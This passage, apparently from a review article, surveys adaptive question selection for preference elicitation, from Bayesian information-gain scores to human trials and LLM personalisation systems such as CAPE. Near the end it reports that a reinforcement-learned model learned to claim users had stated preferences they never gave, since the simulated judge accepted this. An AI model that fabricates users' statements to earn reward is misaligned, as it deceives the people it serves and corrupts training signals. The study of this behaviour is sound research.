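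Fifteen people then took part in two of the simulated tasks, and 12 in a task with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. Participants rated the EIG questions as easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned with EIG. The samples are small, and the study had no random questions to compare with, but both findings fit the theory.

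Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD on artificial data with a block of noisy points along the decision boundary. Uncertainty sampling and query by committee both did badly on this data. But uncertainty sampling matched BALD on many of the real datasets, which suggested to them that those datasets contained little noise. BALD also beat random selection on preference tasks, but these tasks came from regression data, not people's choices.

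The inconsistent answers in the larger Boerstler study showed that noise is a bigger concern with moral questions. A method that picks contested pairs without subtracting the noise would waste some of its questions.

Noise also lowers the scores of good questions. In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the two sets of weights gave the second patient a 69% and a 23% chance of being chosen. If the two sets are equally likely, the same kidney pair has an EIG of only 0.16 bits, less than a third of its score under the three rules.

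### A quick approximation for linear models

For a linear model, Stanford's slides give a one-line score for the next pair. It measures how much the pair would increase the determinant used in D-optimal design:

$$\Delta_D = \log\big(1 + p(1-p)\,x^\top \Sigma\, x\big)$$

As before, *x* lists the differences between the two patients. The matrix *Σ* describes the current uncertainty about the weights, so the score *x*ᵀ*Σx* is the variance of the estimated gap in utility. If the posterior is a normal distribution, its entropy drops by approximately half this score, so the score behaves much like EIG. Two identical patients have *x* = 0, so their score is zero.

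The formula is fast, but it calculates *p* from a single best guess of the weights. The review *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) criticises this kind of shortcut because it relies on a point estimate of what the survey is trying to learn. The problem is worst in the first few questions, when that estimate may be far off. EIG avoids it by averaging over the whole posterior.

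### Information that improves predictions

EIG counts all information about the model's parameters equally, but some of it may not be useful to the person running the survey. For example, a method can achieve a high EIG by measuring how consistent a respondent is instead of what the respondent values. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the formula that averages over such side parameters, so the score counts only information about the parameters of interest.

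A score can also ignore the parameters and aim directly at predictions. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It measures how much the answer to a candidate question *q* should reduce uncertainty about the answer *y*\* to a question *q*\* drawn at random from the target distribution:

$$\text{EPIG}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q_*}\Big[H(y_* \mid q_*) - \mathbb{E}_{y}\,H(y_* \mid q_*, q, y)\Big]$$

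The three rules show how this can change the choice of question. A waiting list might have younger patients who would gain more life years and have more dependents, and older patients who have waited longer. In a choice between a younger and an older patient, rules A and C both favour the younger one, and only rule B favours the older. Because A and C agree on these choices, telling them apart would not change any prediction.

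If every target question is of this kind, the waiting pair has an EPIG of 0.229 bits and the life-years pair has 0.091. EIG ranks the life-years pair higher because that pair is more informative about which rule the respondent follows, but the waiting pair is more informative about the choices that will actually come up.

Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the methods differed most when the pool contained many irrelevant cases. In one simulation with 100,000 candidates and a budget of 50 labels, EPIG did well, but BALD did far worse than random selection because it kept picking extreme cases. Larger pools gave BALD more of these cases to choose from. EPIG had a very clear lead in another test, where the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits.

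None of these tests involved preferences. The paper also notes that in linear models, learning about the parameters usually improves predictions for all cases, so the advantage may be smaller in a typical kidney survey. But linear models can also lead the method to choose extreme cases. In the formula for Δ*D*, the variance grows with the differences between the patients, so a pair with a huge but balanced trade-off can score higher than any realistic pair. If the pool allows it, the software may present a patient with 40 more life years against one who has waited 20 years longer.

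EPIG needs examples of target questions but not answers to them. A kidney programme could use profiles from its real waiting list as targets and still show respondents only invented patients. If no such examples are available, the software can draw targets from the question pool, which worked well in the digit experiments. The main drawback is the amount of computation, because the software has to compare each candidate with many target questions.

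*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) used EPIG to choose questions from the World Values Survey, a large international questionnaire. The software draws 64 samples from the posterior for a respondent and estimates how much each unasked question would reveal about the answers being predicted. The answers came from existing survey records, so no respondent took the adaptive version.

A question is also less useful if people are likely to skip it. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* includes the probability of a response in an "effective" expected information gain (EIG). If a skipped question reveals nothing, a 0.5-bit question that 60% of people answer yields 0.3 bits on average.

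### Looking one question ahead, or several

Software normally uses these scores greedily, considering only the immediate gain from the next question. In the three-rule example, this gives the best possible two-question plan, but in other cases greedy selection can miss the best plan.

Suppose six rules are equally likely, answers contain no noise, and only three pairs are available. Pair X separates rules 1, 2 and 3 from the rest and scores 1 bit. Pair Y separates rules 1 and 2 from the rest, pair Z separates rules 1 and 3 from the rest, and each scores 0.918 bits. A greedy method asks X first, and either of the other pairs then adds 0.459 bits on average, for a total of 1.459 bits. Asking Y and Z instead yields 1.792 bits, because together they identify rules 1, 2 and 3 individually.

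Bıyık and colleagues give a guarantee that greedily chosen questions are at least 63% as informative as the best sequence of the same length. To guarantee 95%, the greedy method may need three times as many questions. They assume a finite pool of questions and perfectly computed scores. They cite a mathematical result about choosing a set of items, which doesn't directly cover a comparison with the best adaptive sequence.

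The computation needed grows quickly as a method plans further ahead. With 300 pairs and two possible answers to each, a greedy method computes 300 scores per question. Looking two questions ahead requires 180,000 scores, and looking three ahead requires 108 million. *Project Hermes* (2026), a system that asks users questions to check health predictions from wearable devices, reports that greedy selection achieved 94% of the information gain of three-step planning on synthetic data. Greedy selection took one or two seconds, compared with more than 30 for three-step planning. This is a single result from another field, but it suggests why many designers settle for greedy selection.

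Software can also do the planning before the survey starts. *Deep Adaptive Design* trains a neural network on simulated respondents to maximise the total information from the sequence of questions. During the survey, the network takes the questions and answers so far and produces the next question almost instantly, without updating a posterior. The same network can serve every respondent.

Rainforth and colleagues report that such networks have chosen better questions than traditional greedy methods. They attribute the improvement both to the longer planning horizon and to avoiding the errors that come from approximating the posterior at every step, so it doesn't show how much planning ahead helps on its own.

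### Where the candidates come from

An adaptive method chooses from a set of candidate questions, and the simplest source of candidates is a pool prepared in advance. Bıyık and colleagues used 500,000 randomly generated pairs of robot movements, while Xu and colleagues used 226 survey statements. A larger pool is more likely to contain an excellent question, but it takes longer to score and may contain more of the odd cases that get high EIG scores. The scores of different candidates don't depend on each other, so a computer can calculate them in parallel.

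If nobody has listed the relevant features, a language model can suggest them. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, asked GPT-4 for ten features that might matter to people choosing news articles, such as whether an article discusses science. Each question compared two options, and each option combined two of these features, which gives 45 options and 990 possible pairs of options. Their software scored the pairs by EIG, and GPT-4 then turned the highest-scoring pair into an ordinary question with an example for each option.

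GPT-4 also ranked the features by importance, and the software gave higher-ranked features wider priors. This tends to raise their scores, so GPT-4's guesses influence which questions come first.

*GUIDE* (2026) uses several generators that propose different types of question as simple templates. The system selects the template with the highest expected information gain (EIG), and a language model writes out only that one, which limits how much the model is used. The choice is greedy by default, but the system can optionally check whether a question would lead to a more informative follow-up. Users can also state preferences in their own words, which update the same posterior as their answers do.

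In both systems, the software scores a list of features, and the language model then turns that list into the question the respondent reads. The score therefore doesn't account for the question's wording. If an example article is about a scandal as well as science, the respondent may react to the scandal, but the software will treat the answer as evidence about science.

In Choudhury and colleagues' method, a language model writes complete questions before the software scores them. The model first lists hypotheses about the user and discards those that conflict with earlier answers. It then writes a varied set of multiple-choice questions and predicts how a user who fitted each hypothesis would answer. The software uses those predictions to calculate each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

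A language model can generate questions from the conversation so far, or it can also use a list of hypotheses and write questions intended to split them roughly in half. Using the list can make the questions more informative, but they may be too closely tailored to the hypotheses that happen to be on it.

The list of hypotheses is another weak point. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models are far too confident in a few possibilities, so they prompted for diverse hypotheses and gave equal probability to all those that remained. Even so, a preference missing from the list has no influence on the scores.

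### Every score depends on the response model

A candidate's score is always the response model's prediction of how much the survey will learn, so it can be wrong if the model is wrong. Suppose the software in the three-rule example assumes that 10% of answers are flips, but the real rate is 30%. It scores the life-years pair at 0.531 bits, but the answer is worth only 0.119 bits. If the respondent chooses the first patient, the software raises the probability of rule A to 90% instead of the correct 70%.

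An error of this kind may not change the ranking of the pairs, and here the life-years pair is still the best first question. But no one could detect the error from the scores, because the software calculates them with the same wrong flip rate. Rainforth and colleagues accept this dependence on the model as more or less unavoidable, since any method has to predict answers that nobody has given yet. They add that simpler rules of thumb can be the better choice when an accurate model isn't available.

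## How much adaptation saved in trials with human respondents

Simulated respondents usually follow the response model exactly, so trials with real people are needed to show whether adaptive selection still helps when the model is only an approximation. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign people to an adaptive or a non-adaptive questionnaire, estimate each person's preferences from the answers, and use the estimates to predict that person's other choices. Most of these trials come from economics and marketing, where the scenarios involve gambles, delayed payments, cameras or laptops.

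In some of these trials, the groups also differed in question format or analysis, so the choice of questions may explain only part of the result.

### Trials against random selection

Adaptive questions did better than random ones in the COVID-19 study by Johnston and colleagues, the trial closest to the kidney example. Every respondent answered both kinds, so differences between people could not favour either method.

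Imai and Camerer (2016), in *Estimating Time Preferences from Budget Set Choices Using Optimal Adaptive Design*, compared adaptive selection with a random sequence and a fixed sequence. They recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and asked each one 20 hypothetical questions about dividing a sum of money between an earlier and a later date. Their model has three parameters: how much a person discounts each day of delay, how much extra weight they give to money available today, and how quickly additional money loses its value to them. The researchers allowed 175 combinations of parameter values, and the software chose each adaptive question from a pool of 300.

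Their selection score, called EC², measures how concentrated the posterior should become. It adds up the squared probabilities of all the combinations *h* and favours the question *q* whose answer *y* should raise that sum the most:

$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\sum_h p(h \mid y, q)^2\Big] - \sum_h p(h)^2$$

The sum is 1 when one combination is certain and close to 0 when many are equally likely. In the earlier example with three rules, this score is 0.24 for the life-years pair, 0.17 for the waiting pair and 0 for the easy pair, so the pairs rank in the same order as they do under EIG.

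After five adaptive questions, an average of 15 combinations still had a posterior probability above 1%. After five fixed or random questions, the average was 28, and both baselines needed ten questions to reach 15. The fixed sequence did slightly worse than random selection, probably because it could include several uninformative questions in a row. After ten questions, adaptive selection also gave more precise estimates of the two parameters for patience, but not of how quickly extra money loses its value.

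The adaptive method was faster partly because it changed the interest rate sharply from one question to the next. Nearly half of all answers in the trial put the whole sum on a single date, and under adaptive selection respondents often switched between taking everything early and taking everything late. A switch like this narrows the estimate of a respondent's patience more than if they had taken everything early again.

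The finding that adaptive selection needed half as many questions is based on the count of surviving combinations, which measures the model's certainty, not its accuracy. Imai and Camerer did not report how well the estimates predicted new choices. They also fixed the noise in the response model at the lowest level their software could handle, effectively assuming that respondents were almost perfectly consistent. If respondents were less consistent than that, the posterior narrowed too quickly under all three methods. For the median respondent in the adaptive group, the posterior standard deviation of the daily discount factor was below one millionth. Nearly all the probability was on one of the five values the researchers allowed, and that much certainty is hard to believe after 20 answers from a real person.

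### Trials against standard questionnaires

Economists often measure attitudes to risk with price lists. Each row offers a choice between two gambles, and the gamble on the right becomes more attractive with each row. The respondent marks the first row where they prefer the gamble on the right. Lists for patience work the same way, with payments on different dates instead of gambles.

In *Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences*, Toubia, Johnson and colleagues compared price lists with adaptive questions in an online trial. Their software scored each candidate question by how much it should increase a determinant, much like the quick approximation for linear models described earlier. Like Johnston and colleagues, they prepared a table of every possible path through the questions. The table for the 20 questions on patience had just over a million rows.

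The risk model had three parameters, for distorted probabilities, the diminishing value of money and attitudes to losses. The patience model had two, a discount rate and a preference for money available now. Before either questionnaire, respondents did a task that the researchers later used to test the predictions. The risk groups stated the most they would pay for each of eight gambles. The patience groups gave, eight times, the amounts that would make them indifferent between an earlier and a later payment. One in every 100 participants received a real payout based on their answers.

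| | Risk: adaptive | Risk: price lists | Patience: adaptive | Patience: price lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 125 | 128 | 150 | 146 |
| Questions | 16 choices | 3 lists, 35 rows | 20 choices | 15 lists, 75 choices |
| Median prediction error | $8.40 | $12.83 | $17.31 | $17.43 |
| Average time (minutes) | 2.95 | 3.26 | 2.42 | 4.04 |

For risk, the adaptive questions reduced the median error by about a third in roughly the same time, but the analysis seems to have differed too. Toubia and colleagues analysed the adaptive answers with hierarchical Bayes, which estimates everyone's preferences together and pulls unusual individuals' estimates towards the group average. The price lists came from an earlier study and were designed so that a researcher could calculate the three parameters directly from the rows where a person switched. Estimates of loss aversion were about six times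 as spread out in the price-list group, and a few of its members had absurdly large predicted payments. Pooling information across people would have reduced such extremes, so it may account for part of the adaptive method's advantage.

The comparison for patience is cleaner because both groups' answers were analysed with hierarchical Bayes. The two questionnaires were equally accurate, and the adaptive one took 40% less time. It used 73% fewer choices, but each took about 7.3 seconds, compared with 3.2 seconds in a price list. People can get through a price list quickly because neighbouring rows are so similar. The reduction in questions therefore overstates the effort saved.

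Toubia and colleagues also describe a survey of 244 homeowners that used both approaches. The standard lists showed no difference in patience between people who owed more than their home was worth and other homeowners. In the adaptive estimates, those who owed more had higher discount rates and a stronger preference for immediate rewards. This fits other research on people's use of credit, so the adaptive estimates may have been less noisy, but the survey had no independent measure of patience to confirm this.

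Adaptive questions did not always improve on a standard questionnaire. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multiattribute Preferences*, Netzer and Srinivasan (2011) tested several methods on digital cameras with 12 features. In the simplest, people rated how desirable each level of a feature was and how much each feature mattered to them. Two existing adaptive methods started with the same ratings and then added 21 questions comparing partly described cameras. One was adaptive conjoint analysis (ACA), a widely used commercial product. The other was the fast polyhedral method, which, like volume removal, is designed to shrink the region of possible preferences.

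As a test, respondents ranked four fully described cameras in each of two sets. The ratings alone identified the top-ranked camera 44.9% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess. With the 21 adaptive questions added, ACA identified it 39.8% of the time and the polyhedral method 44.0%. Neither difference from the ratings alone was statistically significant, but there was no sign the extra questions helped. The polyhedral survey also took almost 22 minutes, compared with about 14 for ACA, probably because respondents had to wait six to eight seconds for the software to compute each new comparison.

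### A different kind of adaptive question

Netzer and Srinivasan's own method identified the top-ranked camera 60.6% of the time. It begins with the same desirability ratings, but respondents then rank the features by importance instead of rating them. Next, the software shows two features at a time, and respondents divide 100 points between them according to how much they value moving each feature from its worst level to its best.

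The software first compares the top, middle and bottom features in the ranking. It estimates the features in between by drawing a straight line, and then looks for the gap where this guess could be furthest off:

$$\text{largest possible error} = \frac{(W_{\text{top}} - W_{\text{bottom}}) \times \text{number of features in between}}{2}$$

For a gap between two features, the largest possible error is the difference in their estimated importance times half the number of features between them. For one respondent, estimated importance was 21.36 for resolution, 8.48 for battery life and 0.70 for video clips. Four features lay between resolution and battery life, so the largest possible error there was 12.88 × 4 / 2 = 25.8. Five lay between battery life and video clips, giving 7.78 × 5 / 2 = 19.5. The software therefore chose price, a feature from the middle of the upper gap, and compared it with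 resolution and with battery life. It then moved to the lower gap, where it still had no data on five features.

This rule needs neither a posterior nor a prediction of the respondent's answers. It relies on the respondent's own ranking, which is simple to collect but makes it harder to tell what adaptation contributed. With the ranking and one comparison, the method identified the top-ranked camera 51.9% of the time, while the ratings and the two older adaptive methods averaged 42.9%. About half of the new method's lead therefore came from the ranking stage and the rest from asking more comparisons. A fixed list of comparisons might have produced some of that remaining gain too.

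### Trials against balanced and optimised fixed sets

To measure the effect of adaptation, Netzer and Srinivasan ran a second trial on laptops with 14 features. One group answered an average of 19.3 comparisons chosen by the new adaptive method. Another answered 21 comparisons of the same kind from a balanced fixed design, in which every feature appeared three times. A third group answered 25 comparisons in ACA. Respondents also ranked four sets of four laptops, two sets before the questionnaire and two after.

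| | New adaptive method | Balanced fixed set | ACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 65 | 58 | 66 |
| Top-ranked laptop identified | 54.2% | 46.1% | 46.2% |
| Pairs of laptops put in the right order | 71.2% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| Correlation with the person's ranking | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The adaptive method identified the top-ranked laptop 8.1 percentage points more often than the fixed set. The reported standard errors imply a standard error of about 4.9 points for this difference, so it is significant at the 5% level only on a one-sided test. The adaptive method was also ahead on the other two measures, but those differences were not statistically significant.

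The trial does not establish Netzer and Srinivasan's conclusion that the adaptive choice of comparisons played an important role, because the fixed group never ranked the features. In the camera trial, the ranking and a single comparison gave a lead of nine points over the rating-based methods, as large as the whole gap here. A better test would have both groups rank the features and vary only how the software chooses the comparisons.

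Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues, in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, came closer to isolating the effect of how questions are chosen. They randomly assigned 500 online panel members to four questionnaires, 125 to each. In each of 16 questions, respondents picked one of four cameras described by price, resolution, battery life, zoom and size. The researchers analysed all the answers with hierarchical Bayes, so the groups differed only in how the questions were chosen.

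Two of the four questionnaires were fixed. One was a balanced design, which is close to optimal if every answer is equally uncertain. The other was optimised using a pilot survey of 50 students, so that the cameras in each question would be about equally attractive to the average person. The third questionnaire used an older polyhedral method, and the fourth used the paper's new adaptive method.

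The new method estimates the respondent's weights after each answer, penalising large weights so that one careless answer cannot change the estimate too much. It then looks for cameras that seem about equally attractive to the respondent, favouring those that differ in ways the earlier answers reveal least about. The older method treats each answer as a firm limit on the possible weights, so a single mistake can rule out the respondent's true preferences for the rest of the survey.

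Respondents then answered four random questions of the same type and ranked six new cameras. Abernethy and colleagues measured how often each method predicted the four answers, how often it identified the top-ranked camera, and how closely its predicted ranking matched the real one. They calculated the mean and median of each measure for estimates based on 3 to 8 questions and for those based on 9 to 16. The new method had the best result for five of the six medians but only three of the six means, or eight of the 12 comparisons.

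The researchers also tested the new method against each rival separately. It was never significantly worse, and it was significantly better than each rival at least once. A single significant win is fairly easy to get, since there were six chances to find a difference from each rival. The result makes a small advantage over both fixed sets plausible, but the evidence is much weaker than the eight-percentage-point lead in the laptop trial might suggest.

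The paper's simulations suggest one reason the advantage might be small. When simulated respondents answered reliably, both adaptive methods beat both fixed sets in every condition. When answers were noisy, the new method beat both fixed sets in only half the conditions. It did worst relative to the fixed sets when answers were noisy and respondents had similar preferences. If people want much the same thing, one well-designed questionnaire suits nearly everyone, so tailoring it helps little.

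### How many questions the savings amount to

The camera trial by Netzer and Srinivasan also shows how accuracy changed as the questionnaire went on. They repeated their analysis using only the first few comparisons from each person:

| Comparisons used | Top-ranked camera identified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.9% |
| 3 | 57.7% |
| 5 | 60.6% |
| 7 | 60.6% |
| 13 | 64.4% |
| All (up to 21) | 60.6% |

Five comparisons did as well as the full questionnaire. Stopping once no remaining gap in importance exceeded three standard errors would have cut the average number of comparisons from 17.8 to 5.7 without changing the hit rate.

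The researchers suggest that accuracy fell after 13 comparisons because respondents were getting tired. The evidence for this is thin. Each of the 52 respondents ranked two sets of cameras, which gives 104 predictions, and the drop from 64.4% to 60.6% is a difference of four predictions.

The early plateau in the table shows that the survey could have been about 12 questions shorter, but not that its questions were well chosen or that adaptation saved those 12. ACA was much less accurate, yet it also plateaued early, identifying the top-ranked camera 39.8% of the time after both 11 and 21 questions. To measure what adaptation saved, researchers would have to find how many fixed questions it takes to reach the same accuracy. Imai and Camerer made a similar comparison, but of the model's certainty rather than its accuracy, and found that five adaptive questions achieved as much certainty as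 ten fixed ones.

Survey time also falls proportionally less than the number of questions. The full camera survey took 906 seconds on average, and Netzer and Srinivasan estimate that a version with seven comparisons would have taken about 760. Cutting about 60% of the comparisons would have saved only 16% of the time, because people still had to rate the levels and rank the features.

### From cameras and gambles to other decisions

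The models in the economics trials had only two or three parameters. The camera and laptop trials covered 5 to 14 features, but their models added up the value of each feature, so these trials cannot show how well adaptive selection works when features interact.

The tests of accuracy also resembled the questionnaires. Some changed the format. Toubia and colleagues used choices between gambles to predict the prices people would pay, and Netzer and Srinivasan used comparisons of single features to predict choices between whole products. Both are harder than predicting answers to a few leftover questions. But the tests used the same kinds of gambles or products as the questionnaires and took place in the same session. The researchers did not check whether the estimates predicted a purchase or an investment, or even the same person's answers a week later.

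The test questions were also harder than many everyday choices. Netzer and Srinivasan left out sets in which one product was at least as good as another on every feature, and for the camera trial they picked sets with especially difficult trade-offs. All the methods would probably predict easier choices well, so the differences between them might be smaller in a real shop. The papers also do not report how often respondents would have picked the same laptop twice, so a hit rate of 54% could be far below the best possible result or fairly close to it.

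Most participants in these trials were students, online workers or members of survey panels, and the researchers were usually testing a method they had developed themselves. Results can look less favourable when someone else runs the test. For example, the developers of the fast polyhedral method reported that it predicted choices better than ACA, but Netzer and Srinivasan found only a small difference that could have been due to chance, and neither method did better than plain ratings.

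## Where the savings come from when language models are personalised

A chatbot can ask even fewer questions than a survey. Someone who asks how to treat lower back pain might be a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail or a patient who wants simple advice, and neither is likely to fill in a questionnaire before getting a reply. Several research teams have built systems that ask a few questions and then tailor the reply to the answers. The reported savings are large, but three things can produce them. The system may start with information about what most people prefer, infer answers to questions it never asked, or adapt its questions to the person, and only the last is adaptive selection.

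### A small example of the three gains

Suppose a chatbot needs to know whether a user wants plain or technical language, whether they want worked examples and whether they want citations. Plain language is preferred by 60% of users, of whom 80% want examples and 5% want citations. Of the 40% who want technical language, 30% want examples and 60% want citations. Within each group, wanting examples is independent of wanting citations. The chatbot can ask two questions, and users answer reliably.

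| What the chatbot does | Preferences it gets right on average, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Asks nothing and assumes what most people want | 1.93 |
| Asks about language and examples, assumes what most people want on citations | 2.73 |
| Asks the same two questions, infers the preference on citations from the answers | 2.81 |
| Asks about language, then chooses the other question to suit the answer | 2.85 |

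Without asking anything, the chatbot can assume that a user wants plain language, which is right 60% of the time, examples (60%) and no citations (73%). Once it knows which language the user wants, its guess about citations improves from 73% to 81% accuracy. The adaptive version then asks plain-language users about examples, because hardly any of them want citations. It asks users who want technical language about citations, because that is the preference it can predict least well.

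The full system gets 0.92 more preferences right than a chatbot that asks nothing, but adapting the second question accounts for only 0.04 of that. To show this, a study has to include the versions between these two.

### Fifteen criteria and five questions

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* comes closest to doing so. It introduced a method called CAPE and tested it on problems in medicine, mathematics, social reasoning and common sense, with 100 problems in each subject and 50 simulated users per problem. For each problem, CAPE considers 15 criteria for a good reply, such as a conversational tone or formal definitions. A typical user cares about only two to four of them.

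CAPE asks about five criteria, predicts the user's preferences on all 15 and passes the predictions to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, which writes the reply. GPT-4.1 also judges how well the reply fits the user's true preferences. The researchers set the scale so that a reply written with no information about preferences scores 0 and one written with the complete true profile, known as the oracle, scores 100:

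| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model prompted to ask good questions | 22 | 29 | 31 | 18 |
| CollabLLM | 20 | 26 | 25 | 20 |
| Population average, no questions | 73 | 74 | 82 | 72 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 76 | 71 | 55 |
| CAPE | 77 | 80 | 87 | 78 |

The population average gives every user the mean preferences of earlier users. It requires no questions and reaches 72% to 82% of the oracle score. CAPE's five questions add four to six points.

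The prompted language model did badly partly because its instructions were to leave out any preference without evidence in the conversation, so it did not fill those gaps by guessing what most people want.

### What an answer reveals about other preferences

CAPE uses the complete profiles of earlier users to learn how preferences go together. For each criterion, it fits a linear regression that predicts a user's rating from the other 14. The regression takes two inputs for each of those 14 criteria, whether the user has rated it and, if so, the rating. The whole model covers about 400 criteria across the four subjects and has roughly 12,000 parameters, compared with eight billion for the language model in the reinforcement learning comparison.

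In the researchers' example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE first asks both about a conversational tone. One strongly wants it, so CAPE asks next about humour. The other strongly rejects it, which suggests a taste for formality, so CAPE asks about formal definitions. After five questions, it has found all three preferences for each user.

Direct answers alone would reveal much less about a user's preferences. If a user cares about three of the 15 criteria, five questions chosen at random will cover one of them on average. The learned correlations let CAPE use each answer to update its predictions for every criterion it hasn't asked about. When the researchers removed these correlations, CAPE's score improved only very slowly with more questions and stayed close to the population average.

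### How little adaptation added

The researchers also ran CAPE with random questions and changed nothing else. After five questions, random selection had closed 21% of the gap between the population average and the oracle, and adaptive selection had closed 24%. Five adaptive questions did as well as six random ones, a saving of one question in six. Imai and Camerer found a much larger saving of one half in their human trial, although they measured certainty rather than accuracy.

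The population average has a mean score of about 75 across the four subjects, so the gap is about 25 points. Five random questions with inference therefore add roughly five points, and adaptation adds less than one.

Even that saving of one question is uncertain. On the judge's original scale of 1 to 5, random choice scored 0.01 below the best of four adaptive rules in every subject, while scores typically varied by 0.01 to 0.04 between repeated runs. The comparison also favours adaptation because it uses the best of four rules. In mathematics, the two rules that always chose the highest-scoring question scored 4.33 and 4.34, slightly below random choice at 4.36. Expected information gain was not clearly better than simple uncertainty sampling in any subject.

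Choosing questions adaptively adds little here because almost any question helps. Five questions cover a third of the list, and each answer also informs the predictions for the rest. The researchers expect the choice of question to matter more when the list is much longer than the number of questions allowed, or when the model infers less from each answer.

CAPE's regressions may also limit the benefit. Their uncertainty about a criterion combines noise, which is the same whatever the user answers, with uncertainty about the regression weights, which depends on the answers. Only the uncertainty about the weights can make the best next question differ between two users who have answered the same questions. This uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, so CAPE's scores would then depend less on a user's answers.

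CAPE reports needing between 2.5 and more than 15 times fewer questions than reinforcement learning. Adaptive question selection cannot explain most of that difference, since CAPE would need only about one more question if it chose questions at random. In social reasoning and common sense, the reinforcement-learned system did not match CAPE's one-question score even after 15 questions. But after five questions it also scored well below the population-average baseline, which requires no questions.

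### The cost of knowing the population

CAPE learns about the population from questions that other people have already answered. The researchers trained it on 80 problems in each subject, with 50 users per problem, or about 4,000 profiles per subject. For a chatbot with millions of users, collecting that many is a small effort in return for shorter questionnaires. A hospital that wants the moral views of its 30 transplant surgeons has too few people to learn from in this way, so it would have to rely more on direct answers and on choosing good questions.

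Filling the gaps with other people's preferences also works worst for anyone whose preferences don't follow the usual pattern. A surgeon who shares her colleagues' views on waiting time but not on dependents might never be asked the question that would reveal the difference. This is a minor nuisance when it affects a chatbot's tone, but it matters more if software uses the inferred preferences to rank patients.

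All of CAPE's users were simulated, and they answered consistently and briefly. Their preferences may also be more strongly correlated than those of real people. If so, the test overstates how much one answer reveals about a user's other preferences. With real people, each answer would reveal less, so the choice of question might matter more.

### Why trial and error produced a fixed questionnaire

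The CAPE researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, to ask five questions. They used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, and rewarded the model at the end of each conversation based on how well its final reply suited the user. They wanted it to learn both how preferences relate to one another and what to ask next.

The system asked nearly everyone the same questions. In mathematics, a different answer never led to a different next question. In the other subjects, a different answer changed the next question 21% to 28% of the time, compared with 43% to 62% for CAPE. Eight users with quite different preferences for one medical problem all got the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and preventing errors. One of them, a violin maker, wanted the symptoms grouped into recognisable patterns and a pace he could control. He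 had no strong preference on four of the five questions, but the system still asked its usual questions.

The cause seems to be the single reward. A score of 0.7 after five questions does not show which of them helped. There are 360,360 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order, even without adapting them to the user's answers. A sequence that suits many users fairly well brings a steady reward early in training, so training strengthens it. Any departure from it has to raise the reward often enough to stand out from the variation between users. CAPE avoids this problem because each rating in its training profiles provides separate evidence about one criterion.

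The fixed sequence explains only part of the problem, however. The system never adapted in mathematics, yet it scored highest there and beat the population average only in that subject. It adapted most in social reasoning, where it fell 11 points short of that average. The researchers link this to overlap between problems. A standard list works better when many problems share the same criteria, and problems in mathematics and medicine overlapped more than those in the other two subjects.

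The reinforcement learning system had to learn about the population and how to choose questions from the same scarce rewards, so the comparison does not show that reinforcement learning is a poor way to choose questions. The researchers point out that a fairer test would keep CAPE's regressions fixed and train only the choice of question, with a reward after every answer.

They also trained a version with talkative simulated users. It learned to begin questions with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never stated. The simulated user, itself a language model, accepted these false claims, so nothing in training discouraged them.

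### Adapting often without learning much

Other researchers trained CollabLLM from the same Llama model to collaborate better in long conversations. Its next question depended on the previous answer in 28% to 44% of cases, and in mathematics it adapted more often than CAPE (44% against 39%). Yet its replies reached only 20% to 26% of the oracle score.

CollabLLM's questions were too general. It would ask about a user's background and then about how they liked to learn, regardless of which criteria the earlier answers pointed to. The wording changed from user to user, but the answers did little to separate people who wanted different replies. CollabLLM also lacked the data on user preferences that gives the population average its high score. Its poor result shows that a system can change its questions often and still learn little, but it is weak evidence against adaptation itself.

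### Letting a language model supply the possibilities

CAPE needs a list of criteria and thousands of profiles, which many projects don't have. A language model can replace some of this. In *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026), a language model predicts in advance how each of a collection of invented personas would answer every question. These personas then form the prior for a new user. This provides information about a population without a survey, but its accuracy depends on how well the language model represents people. Xu and colleagues instead learn from earlier survey respondents, and they stop asking questions once the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start.

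OPEN, the 2024 system by Handa and colleagues, uses GPT-4 to name the features of news articles and a Bayesian calculation to pick the pairs. It approximates the posterior with a large sample of possible weights, which it redraws after each answer.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN with about 40 people in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two real *New York Times* articles 15 times. The researchers measured how far and how quickly accuracy rose above its level before the first answer. This measure excludes whatever GPT-4's initial guesses added to the starting accuracy, so it reflects only what the system learned from the answers.

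From the same conversation, using OPEN's questions, the Bayesian model predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did, so part of OPEN's advantage came from drawing better inferences from the answers. When the Bayesian model made all the predictions, the questions with the highest expected information gain worked better than the ones GPT-4 wrote.

Both methods in this second result were adaptive, because GPT-4 saw all the earlier questions and answers before it wrote the next one. The study had no group with random or fixed questions, so it doesn't measure the benefit of adaptation. It shows that a calculation picked better questions than a prompt did in early 2024, with a model that is now several generations old.

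Question format also mattered. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open-ended questions helped it much more than pairwise comparisons did, but the full OPEN system still did better. People who saw OPEN's feature lists without GPT-4's plain wording gave less useful answers, and one described being "thoroughly confused".

Participants also ranked the features by importance, but these rankings predicted their choices less well than the weights OPEN had learned. This is a reason for caution about methods that begin with a ranking, such as the one Netzer and Srinivasan tested on cameras, though their software then measured the gaps between the ranked features.

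### Checking the language model's hypotheses

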